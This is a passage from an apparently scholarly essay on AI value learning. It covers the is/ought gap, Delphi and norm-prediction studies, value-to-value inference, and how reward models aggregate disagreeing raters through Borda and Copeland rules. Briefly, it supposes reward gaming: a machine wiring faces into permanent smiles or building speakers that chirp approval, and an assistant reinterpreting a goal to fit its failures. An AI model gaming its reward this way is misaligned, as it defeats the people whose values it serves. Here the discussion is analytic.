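In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the broader objection that every method of learning from data about people's behaviour faces Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". Someone who picks answer A over answer B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment or a passing whim, conforming, misunderstanding the question, or trying to influence what the machine does later. The recorded choice is the same in every case, and Spizzirri says that no amount of further behavioural data would resolve the ambiguity.

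He treats two problems as one. The first is whether she acted on a whim, which is a question of fact that more data can help to answer. A company can ask her again next week, explain the question more clearly, or tell her that nobody will see her answer. Armstrong's result means that the company must also make some assumption about how her behaviour reflects her mind, but people make such assumptions successfully every day. The second problem is whether the machine ought to do what she prefers, and no record of her choices can settle that.

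Spizzirri is right about that second question, but the same gap exists for approval. Even when the mother says "You shouldn't have thrown that away", her saying so is only a fact about her. The objection therefore gives no reason to prefer either approval or comparisons.

A designer can respond by assuming a moral framework and using the data only to fill in the details. For instance, she might assume that an assistant ought to promote what its user values, and use comparisons to learn what that is. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a moral commitment. That is true, but the designer never claimed to derive it from the data. She can defend it with moral arguments, as people defend other principles. His better criticism is of the assumption that a person's values take the form of a single reward function, which the emigrant's dilemma gives some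 reason to doubt.

The moral premise a designer needs also depends on which signal she uses. If the machine learns from people's choices, she has to hold that it ought to give them what they choose, and if it learns from their approval, that it ought to do what they would approve of. For an assistant doing the smoker's weekly shopping, the first premise favours buying cigarettes and the second favours not buying them unless he asks. More data about the smoker would improve predictions of both his choices and his approval, but the designer would still have to decide whether respecting him means following his habits or his wish to be rid of them.

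## Can a machine extend approval to new cases without the rational relations between values?

A family can react to its household assistant thousands of times and still leave most situations unjudged, such as a wasps' nest in the letterbox or a neighbour who wants to borrow the spare key. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but his behaviour has never shown this because he has never found one there. The problem grows with a machine's abilities. A very powerful machine would need to predict people's attitudes to things that have never happened, whereas a program that only picks the next song needs to know about songs.

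A machine could treat a new case like the old ones it resembles. Any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so the machine needs a way to determine which similarities matter.

### Tiny smiling faces

Yudkowsky objected to Hibbard's plan to reward machines for signs of human happiness. He argued that such a machine, once powerful enough, might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces.

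In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky argues largely by counting. Suppose people have labelled six of a machine's ten pictures as smiles or non-smiles. There are 16 ways to sort the other four, all consistent with the labels. With real photographs, the number of concepts that fit the labels is too large to write out. In Yudkowsky's example, people label some smiles as positive, and some frowns, two cats, a boat and a car as negative. The machine is later given galaxies and molecule-sized smiley faces to classify. One concept that fits its training includes the molecular faces and another excludes them. The labelled pictures don't favour either concept, so the machine's choice depends on how it generalises.

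Testing the machine on new examples may not reveal the mistake. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he says may not be true, about army researchers who trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network correctly classified 100 photographs it had not been trained on, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

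Yudkowsky also thinks people draw the boundaries of their concepts to suit their purposes, usually without noticing. Someone sorting paintings would say the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. Some new cases also raise considerations that didn't affect the old labels. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, because no ancient Greek was on life support.

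Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, calls the scenario contradictory because it supposes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. In an email exchange headed *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he added that he had already revised the proposal so that the machine would keep relearning how to recognise people and their happiness, with people's agreement as its reward for getting this right. Yudkowsky answered that the machine could easily tell the two apart and still count both as smiles. He argued that rewarding agreement would only move the problem, since the machine might build tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!"

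Hibbard's better reply to the point about classification was that people learn one another's categories well enough to know what they mean, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine could learn them too if it were rewarded for classifying things as people do. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a molecular smiley face isn't a human being.

Language models have since settled much of this dispute in Hibbard's favour. They learn from text in which people talk about smiles and happiness in many situations, and a current model can explain why a microscopic picture of a smile isn't a happy person. Yudkowsky's counting argument shows that a few labels fit many different concepts, but these models learn from much more than a few labels.

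Two parts of the objection remain. First, a machine may know what people mean by happiness and still receive its reward for something else, such as whatever a face detector picks up. Yudkowsky points out that even a perfect smile detector wouldn't help, because the machine could score highest by wiring people's faces into permanent smiles. Second, Hibbard's answer depends on there being a consensus for the machine to learn, and there was none in cases like Terri Schiavo's.

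### Predicting the verdict

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a machine moral approval directly by training a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdworker judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On situations outside its training data, its judgements matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, the best-known language model at the time.

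The public soon found stranger verdicts. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. These answers don't contradict one another, but few parents would set the limit that high. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot as "bad" and becoming a cyborg as "acceptable". Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi's makers acknowledged it had trouble with unlawful acts, such as running a red light because one is in a hurry.

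Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) evaluated Delphi more fully in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, comparing it with GPT-4, which scored 79.5%. They concluded that machines need explicit moral teaching. The comparison favours Delphi, though, because it had trained on judgements from the same collection. GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included worked examples, so much of its original deficit may have come from a prompt that didn't show what sort of answer the researchers wanted.

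Delphi was also tested on 259 situations with added details, to see how it handled context. Whenever a detail changed people's judgement of an act, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. In 74.5% of cases, it also matched the size of the change. Another test paired 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these, most often for poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%. It had apparently learned both how people treat the poor and how they think the poor ought to be treated, and the wording affected which of the two its answers reflected.

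Newer language models predict ordinary social norms very well without special training. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) paired 37 behaviours with 15 places to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. In the study, 555 Americans rated how appropriate the behaviour was, about 40 per scenario, and GPT-4.5 estimated the average ratings. Its estimates were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro was closer than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 96%.

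The participants gave their own opinions, while the models were asked to predict the average rating, so the comparison was hardly fair. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate how appropriate a behaviour is are mostly estimating a shared norm. Still, the models made some peculiar mistakes, and tended to make the same ones. GPT-4.5 predicted that people would rate reading in church 2.73 on a scale from 0 to 9, but they rated it 6.43. It also predicted 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72.

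People have often written about crying on a bus, so accuracy there is limited evidence about new situations. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), 14 models judged pairs of sentences written for the study and preferred the better version in 97 to 100% of pairs. This suggests that language models can do more than repeat verdicts from their training data. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test. The researchers took 30 moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something different. In these examples, negative ratings mean that the act is immoral.

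| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cut off a local elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Closed the lift door before an elderly neighbour could get in | −2.36 | −3.47 |
| Closed the lift door before an elderly mosquito could get in | 1.22 | −3.28 |
| Always pays off debts before buying things for themselves | 2.56 | 3.70 |
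| Always pays off debts before buying food for their children | −0.32 | 3.81 |

GPT-4o-mini did respond to some changes. When someone took a wounded soldier's hand to gain information instead of breaking it, the model's rating rose slightly more than people's did. It is a small model from 2024, and a stronger one may well get the mosquito case right. The examples are useful mainly because they separate the wording of a case from the reason behind the judgement, either of which a learner might rely on. Shutting out a mosquito sounds like shutting out a neighbour, but the reason for holding the door is that somebody wants to use the lift, and a learner that had grasped this would get both cases right.

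### Inferring one value from another

de Font-Reaulx proposes to use such reasons. People can often predict what strangers value in situations the strangers have never faced. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom either, because the cousin presumably values his health. Many of our values serve other, more basic ones, so a machine that knows the basic ones and understands the world can work out the rest. This is value-to-value inference.

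He illustrates it with Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A machine can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she values not having flu. It can then reason forwards to other things she would value for the same purpose. The proposed formula for the value of an outcome *o* to a person is

> V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

where r(o) is what she values in *o* for its own sake, and each xᵢ is something else she cares about that *o* might affect. The impact on any one of these is

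> Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The first bracket is the value she can expect with regard to x if *o* happens, and the second is the value she can expect if it doesn't. All the probabilities are her own estimates, so a person who mistakenly thinks vaccines don't work will assign them no value.

Suppose having flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. If she thinks vaccination cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, the vaccination is worth −4 − (−10), or 6. If she learns she is already immune, it is worth 0. An ordinary utility function gives each outcome a number but doesn't represent why she values it, so a machine that had recorded only a liking for vaccinations might keep offering them to her even though she is immune.

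Statistics could fill some of the gaps without the rational relations between values. Spotify, for example, predicts which unfamiliar bands someone will like from the tastes of similar listeners. But de Font-Reaulx argues that this fails where values depend heavily on personal circumstances, and where an event has no precedent. The instrumental relations between values do extend to unprecedented events. Nobody has shown how they would react to a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation, but it would ruin nearly everything people are known to care about, so their attitude to it should be easy to infer.

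His conclusion that this refutes the irreducible complexity of human values is too strong. His list of things people value includes burgers, free speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. Someone may value the tiger's survival for its own sake, and then a machine has to learn r(o) from her reactions because it can't derive that value from her other values.

### A telephone call in a borrowed voice

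Suppose the mother was pleased when a friend admitted she had missed a birthday party because she was tired, rather than inventing a migraine. The mother also approved of a builder who told her, before she signed the contract, that his price didn't include fixing the damp in the back wall. When the household assistant asks her why, she says of the friend, "I want to know where I stand with people," and of the builder that she can't decide anything sensibly if people hide things from her.

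A company then offers a service that phones elderly relatives every evening in a copy of a family member's voice. The grandmother would believe she was talking to her daughter. No one in the family has reacted to anything like this. If the assistant goes by resemblance, it will sign the grandmother up, because the mother always welcomes warm phone calls to the grandmother.

The mother's reasons support the opposite conclusion. The calls would mislead the grandmother about where she stood with her daughter, and she might make decisions based on that mistake, such as turning down a flat near her son. But the mother also wants her to have company. Suppose the mother assigns a value of 10 to the grandmother knowing where she stands, 4 to her not being lonely, and 0 to the absence of either.

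| What the calls affect | Worth to the mother | Chance with the calls | Chance without them | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grandmother knows where she stands | 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −8 |
| The grandmother isn't lonely | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +2 |

The total is −6, so the assistant predicts that the mother would disapprove. If the grandmother knew about the copied voice and had asked for it, the call would sound the same, but the chance in the top row would stay at 0.9 and the total would be +2.

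The assistant's prediction depends heavily on asking the mother for her reasons. If she had liked the builder's honesty only because it saved her money, and her friend's honesty only because excuses bore her, she would have reacted the same way, but the assistant would have had little reason to expect her to mind the calls.

The inference also has a gap. The mother said that *she* wants to know where she stands, so the assistant can conclude that she would object if somebody telephoned her in a copied voice, since that would defeat something she values. It doesn't follow that she minds when the grandmother is deceived. The 10 in the table rests on the assumption that she does, and means-end reasoning can't establish that. The assistant could look for evidence that she cares about honesty towards others, for example that she scolded her son for tricking his sister. Or it could reason, as Clarke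 did about equity, that whatever makes the deception objectionable in her own case makes it objectionable in the grandmother's, unless the two cases differ in some relevant way.

### Is this still sentimentalism?

Hume would not object to the assistant looking for evidence of what the mother cares about. He gave reason a large role in ethics, including tracing the consequences of actions and noticing how cases are alike, and held only that feeling supplies the ends. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts and quotes Hume's example of the man who exercises for his health but can't finally say why he hates pain. The inferences follow a chain of reasons like this one, which ends in something the person wants for no further reason.

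*Morality is Contextual* (2025) describes a method close to Hume's programme of collecting what people approve of and looking for common features. The method groups scenarios by how people judge them, uses a language model to find features shared within each group, and predicts judgements of new scenarios from those features. The features are purely descriptive, so all the moral content comes from people's judgements.

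Hume can also allow for mistaken beliefs. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do for a man who likes smoking only because he wrongly believes it is harmless. For Hume, the man's desire depends on a factual error and should fade once somebody corrects it.

A rationalist also claims that consistency can correct an end that involves no factual error. Suppose the mother knows everything about the telephone service and likes the idea. She would be furious if her own daughter did the same to her in thirty years, but when the assistant asks her what the difference is, she can't think of one. The rationalist would say she has made a mistake. Hume would probably say that she hasn't yet taken up the general point of view, and that she would feel differently if she set her own convenience aside. They disagree only if she does set it aside and still feels the same.

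### Working from both ends

The usual method for settling such conflicts in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls. You start with judgements about particular cases and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you give up whichever has less support from your other beliefs, and continue until your beliefs are coherent. In 1951, Rawls proposed only the first half, finding the pattern in many people's judgements, and Jiang and colleagues regard Delphi as a large-scale version of it. By 1971, Rawls thought that principles of justice must sometimes overrule what most people believe.

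Jiang and colleagues built a small mechanical version of the full method. Their hybrid system breaks a description into parts, gets Delphi's verdict on each part and on several paraphrases, and adds verdicts from ten general rules such as "do not kill". It then marks which verdicts can't all be right and finds the answer that leaves the least conflict. For example, Delphi rated "mass genocide for greater good" as neutral. The hybrid changed this to negative because the neutral verdict conflicted with Delphi's negative verdict on mass genocide and with the rule against killing. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions of this kind from the public website, but 2.0% less accurate on ordinary situations.

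This example seems to favour the rationalist because consistency corrects a plainly wrong verdict, but the correction depends on most of the surrounding verdicts being sound. Consistency shows that something has to change, and the weight of the other judgements determines what. If Delphi had approved of mass genocide under every other description, and nobody had added a rule against killing, the same procedure would have thrown out any verdict that condemned it.

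Learning the dispositions behind people's approval may be enough for some moral progress. *Value learning for moral essentialists* distinguishes a machine that learns the rules people follow from one that learns the intuitions and dispositions behind their judgements. In the 1700s, the first machine would have accepted slavery, while the second might have become an abolitionist. Many people of the time pitied suffering when they saw it and objected to being treated arbitrarily themselves, so they already had much of what they needed to condemn slavery. A sentimentalist can attribute the machine's abolitionism to pity, and a rationalist can attribute it to the demand that any difference in treatment be justified by a relevant difference between people. The machine would need both, because with pity alone it could have cared only about the people it saw, and with consistency alone it could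 have concluded that nobody deserved protection.

Reflective equilibrium requires a machine to revise even its final values, the things it values for their own sake, which again raises Petersen's problem of what it could measure them against. Besides Bostrom's sealed envelope, Petersen suggests that a goal can be vague enough to leave something to learn. Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. We could say he acquired a new final value, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what that involved. Either way he improved, and Petersen is content to call it learning. The standard, or "umpire", is coherence, the overall fit among all the machine's beliefs and goals, any of which can be revised.

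He gives the example of the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia and moving to Harvard. Raiffa and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines three:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. The weights can't be settled by arithmetic. Petersen argues that there must be a better and a worse answer, or we wouldn't agonise over such decisions. But after doing their calculations, the Raiffas committed themselves in every way except formally and waited a week to see how they slept. Hume would have approved of this test, since they used their feelings to judge the result of their reasoning.

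Petersen concedes much of Hume's case by admitting that coherence can't be a machine's only goal, because there must already be something for it to make coherent. Designers ought to worry, too, that a machine could become more coherent by getting a goal wrong. When we can't reach some grapes, we can restore coherence by finding a ladder or by deciding that they were probably sour. Petersen calls the second remedy "thinkful wishing", adjusting a goal to fit the facts. Similarly, an assistant that can't make the grandmother less lonely might conclude that she really values solitude. Its beliefs and goals would then fit together better, and the simplest way to expose the error would be to ask her.

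Asking the mother may not settle the case. She has set her convenience aside and knows all the facts, yet she still approves of deceiving the grandmother in a way she would never accept for herself. An assistant built on Hume's view could point out the mismatch and see whether it troubled her. If it didn't, her approval would stand, and the assistant would arrange the calls unless other people's feelings counted against them. An assistant built on Clarke's view would conclude that one of her two attitudes is wrong. It would still need a reason to side with the grandmother, because the mother could become consistent by agreeing to let her own daughter deceive her one day.

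## Is human approval too varied to define one value?

The mother's approval can settle the question of the telephone calls only if hers is the approval that counts. Her brother might think the calls disgraceful, and the grandmother, if somebody asked her, might prefer a false daughter to an empty evening. A machine that serves a family, or a country, has to do something with all of these reactions. Critics argue that it can't get a single value out of them:

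1. If approval defines what is valuable, it must put the options in one order, from best to worst.
2. People's approvals put the same options in many different orders.
3. Any rule for combining those orders relies on a further value, such as giving everyone an equal say, which the approvals didn't supply.
4. So approval alone can't define one value.

The argument is strongest against the view that approval is the standard of value, because someone who uses approval only as evidence of value can suppose that some of the conflicting reactions are mistaken.

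### How much does approval vary?

People don't always give the same answer to the same moral question. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult. A machine can handle most of this inconsistency by asking repeatedly and using the most common answer. If someone's answers split evenly, she may have no settled view.

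When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the people it hired to compare answers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. But forcing people to choose can make them look more divided than they are. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines how much of such disagreement reflects lasting differences between people and how much comes from raters who had no preference but had to pick an answer.

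People may also agree more about what is acceptable than about what is best. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), three people judged several answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79.4% of the prompts, more than one answer was acceptable to at least two of the three people. For 19.6%, only one answer was, and for 0.9%, none was. Two out of three is a lenient threshold, but the result is encouraging for approval signals because two people who prefer different answers may still approve of both.

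The best-known study of differences between cultures is *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues. On a website, people from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes had failed and it couldn't save everyone. On the whole they spared people rather than animals and larger groups rather than smaller ones. They were also 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones.

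The researchers sorted the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Indonesia, than in the Western one. It was strongest in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America. The Southern countries also had a weaker preference for people over pets. The players were volunteers, and most were college-educated young men, so the figures describe people drawn to this sort of website more accurately than they describe whole countries.

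Awad and colleagues put three versions of the trolley problem to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found it most acceptable to divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, and least acceptable to push a man in front of it. The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied widely between countries.

Other evidence suggests that people everywhere admire much the same things. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues (2019) searched descriptions of 60 societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 passages where people judged such behaviour, they thought it good. The exception came from the Micronesian islands of Chuuk, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. But the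 study doesn't show what people thought when helping a relative meant failing to return a favour, and most moral disagreements are about conflicts of that kind.

Feedback on language models varies with nationality and background too. For the PRISM dataset (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies. Which models did best depended on whose ratings the researchers counted. In a 2025 study of 15,000 people in five countries, Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues found that people's preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If all the answers sound alike, people can't reveal their differences by choosing among them, so a company could collect millions of comparisons and still underestimate how much its users disagree.

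Approval varies most over time. Gallup polls found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A machine that learned from Americans' approval in 1958 would have discouraged such marriages, and more data from that year would not have corrected it.

Most of these studies suggest that people recognise similar considerations but weigh them differently. This is a smaller problem than if they had nothing in common, but it still supports the critics, because two people who both care about safety and independence can rank the same options in opposite orders.

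### What a voting rule adds

Suppose an old man in a care home refuses his medicine. The robot that brings it can tell the doctor (A), try to persuade him (B), or leave him alone (C). The residents' relatives fall into three equal groups:

- People who worry most about his health would rather it told the doctor, and would accept persuasion as second best (A, B, C).
- People who value privacy want it to persuade him, and would rather it left him alone than reported him (B, C, A).
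- People who value independence want it to leave him alone, and if it must do something, they would rather it told a doctor than nagged him (C, A, B).

Two-thirds of the relatives prefer telling the doctor to persuading, two-thirds prefer persuading to leaving him alone, and two-thirds prefer leaving him alone to telling the doctor. Each relative's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences are circular, so whatever the robot does, a majority would rather it did something else. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't settle the choice either, because if everyone approves of their top two options, each option gets approval from two-thirds of the relatives.

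In this case, majority rule doesn't produce an order. In other cases, different rules produce different orders. Suppose 60% of people rate option A at 1 and option B at 0, while the other 40% rate A at 0 and B at 3.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count who prefers each | 60% | 40% | A |
| Average the ratings | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Stretch everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1, then average | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
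| Count approvals, if people approve of anything above 0 | 60% | 40% | A |
| Count approvals, if people approve only of 2 or more | 0% | 40% | B |

If we count how many people approve and how many disapprove, we assume that each person should have an equal say, however much she cares. If we average the raw ratings instead, we assume that stronger feelings should count for more, and also that one person's 3 is three times another person's 1. We can't tell from the ratings which of these assumptions is right.

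A cleverer rule wouldn't avoid the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The conditions are that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, that its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and that no single person's preferences always decide the group's. A designer therefore has to choose which condition to give up, or use ratings instead of rankings and decide how to compare different people's ratings.

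### The voting rule inside a reward model

Companies that train language models on many people's comparisons of answers are using a voting rule, even if they haven't chosen one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified that rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but doesn't reach the reward model. If a company pools its raters' comparisons anonymously, the hidden context includes each rater's identity and whether she was looking for helpful answers or harmless ones.

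In one example, a chatbot advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This makes its advice slightly better for most users and much worse for the pupils who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when the comparisons contain hidden context, the reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

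> BC(a) = the average, over the alternatives b, of P(a preferred to b)

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the proof that a trained reward model ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any reward. Training stops adjusting an option's reward only when its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its real one. A higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank the options by their real win rates.

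To see how this differs from majority rule, suppose 60% of the relatives want the robot to tell the doctor and 40% want it to persuade the old man. The company also includes the option of a clumsier way to persuade him, which everyone likes less than the original.

| Option | Against telling the doctor | Against persuading | Against persuading clumsily | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the doctor | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
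| Persuade | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Persuade clumsily | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives persuasion the highest score, although most relatives would rather the robot told the doctor. If the company removed the clumsy version, which nobody wants, telling the doctor would win by 60% to 40%. If the company instead added 49 slightly worse versions of persuasion, persuasion would score higher even if 98% of the relatives wanted the robot to tell the doctor. Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates are common because a language model often words the same answer in many ways. The values the system learns can then depend on how many versions of each answer the model produced.

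The company could also take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model, as many do, according to Halpern and colleagues. The model then ranks options by how many of these votes they win, which is known as the Copeland rule. Telling the doctor wins both of its votes, so it comes first. The majority vote has changed what the robot does, although it looks like routine data cleaning. *Differential Voting* (2026) presents training objectives designed to imitate particular voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) concludes that every method of this kind contains a rule for collective decisions, so none is neutral about values, which is what the critics claim.

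As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable over ones that some people love and others hate. That is often what we want from a compromise, though the usual complaint is that it favours bland options. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example above, the 60% could get their way by pretending to like persuasion least, even less than the clumsy version. Persuasion's average would fall to 40%, and telling the doctor would win with 60%.

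A company that preferred to maximise average value would need different data. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to people's numerical ratings recovers the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't be relied on to do so. In the earlier example, if the 40% had rated B at 1 instead of 3, B's average would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.4, below A's 0.6. But 60% of people would still have picked A, so the comparisons would have been the same.

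Pairwise comparisons can also hide a compromise. Suppose half the relatives rank the robot's options A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every comparison is a tie, and B is everybody's second choice. If half instead ranked them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B, every comparison would still be a tie, but A would be the compromise. Asking each person to rank all three options would distinguish the two cases. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that learning about hidden differences between raters requires such three-way rankings.

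Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. When they tested it on data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, the range was wide for answers on which these aims conflicted. When they made the scoring model cautious about such answers, it was much less likely to prefer answers that users get by tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. The method can show that people disagree, but a designer still has to decide how to respond, and the raters didn't supply the preference for caution.

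### Should some judges count for more?

Hume faced a similar problem in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). If beauty depends on feeling, and people's feelings differ, it seems that nobody can be wrong about a poem. Yet Hume thought that anyone who ranked the forgotten translator John Ogilby as Milton's equal would be talking nonsense. He answered that only the feelings of good critics count, and that their joint verdict is the standard of taste. A good critic has strong sense and delicate feeling, is practised, has made many comparisons, and is free from prejudice.

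Hume needs a way to identify these critics without assuming we already know which poems are good. He borrows a story from *Don Quixote* about two of Sancho Panza's relatives, who tasted wine from a barrel. One said it was good apart from a hint of leather, and the other said it was good apart from a hint of iron. Everybody laughed at them until someone emptied the barrel and found an old key on a leather strap at the bottom.

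A machine could use this method to decide whose approval to trust. If one relative says that the old man is refusing his medicine because it makes him sick, and he turns out to have been vomiting at night, the machine has a reason to give her reactions more weight in future. But the key showed only that the tasters could detect leather and iron, not whether a hint of leather spoils a wine. Similarly, the relative has shown that she notices things about the old man, but equally observant people may still disagree about whether his independence matters more than his health.

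Hume admits that even good critics would still differ in some ways. A young man prefers Ovid, he says, and a man of fifty may prefer Tacitus. People also take more easily to characters from their own age and country. He thinks it is useless to look for a standard that would reconcile such differences when neither side is at fault. So Hume doesn't expect approval to put everything in one order. He is less tolerant about morals, and thinks a poem has a real fault if it describes vicious conduct without condemning it. That seems right for cruelty, but he doesn't explain how to tell a vice from an unfamiliar custom.

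He also gives a reason to doubt how much people agree. Everyone who speaks of virtue praises it, because the word itself expresses praise, so two people can both say that justice is good and mean quite different things by "justice". Some of Curry's 961 passages may agree partly for this reason, since a word like "brave" is already a compliment.

### What nearly everyone shares

Another reply is that a value need not rank every option. On one version, "human values" means only the moral intuitions that the great majority of people share because of their common evolved psychology. These intuitions clearly rule out killing everyone and favour fairness, but they give little guidance on how to balance freedom against social cohesion, where people disagree. The result is a partial order, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

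This works well as a minimum standard, and it fits a result about reward models. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) proves that if everyone prefers a safe course of action to an unsafe one, the learned reward ranks them in that order too, however much people disagree about everything else. This is because anyone who ranks the unsafe action above some third option must rank the safe one above that option too, so the safe action does at least as well against every third option, and it always wins against the unsafe one. But the proof requires unanimity, and with near-duplicates in the data, the learned reward can still reverse a preference that 98% of people share.

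A shared core also leaves a lot undecided. Nearly everyone thinks it matters both that the old man takes his medicine and that nobody bullies him, but the relatives disagree about what to do when the two conflict. If the standard doesn't settle this, the robot still has to do something when he pushes the cup away, and doing nothing is one of the disputed options. Asking him or following the care home's rules may be sensible, but neither follows from the shared core.

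Evolution is also a problematic source for the core, because it probably gave people loyalty to their own group as well as a sense of fairness. Universal concern for strangers seems to have developed much later. A designer who kept fairness and dropped group loyalty would be choosing between intuitions that may be equally widespread.

### A value for each group

A designer could let the machine learn several values instead of looking for one that everybody shares. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over people produces inaccurate rewards and serves some groups badly, so they train a model that adapts to individual users. For matters of taste, such as how long someone's emails should be, adapting to each user solves most of the problem.

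Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate what values mean from how much they matter. People compare courses of action by each value, for instance by asking which is safer, and then say which they prefer overall. From the first kind of answer the program learns a score for every value, which the whole society shares. From the second it sorts people into groups and learns a set of weights for each:

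> reward for group j = w₁ × (score on value 1) + w₂ × (score on value 2) + …

Suppose a camera in the old man's bedroom scores 4 for safety and −3 for independence. For relatives who weight safety at 0.7 and independence at 0.3, the camera is worth 2.8 − 0.9, or 1.9. For those with the opposite weights, it is worth 1.2 − 2.1, or −0.9. The program can predict both reactions and show why they differ, which a single reward can't. The method assumes that people nearly agree about what each value means, so Hume's point about words like "justice" is a problem for it. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems. *AllotNet* (2026), which learns several value profiles for decisions about humanitarian aid, used an invented population for its test.

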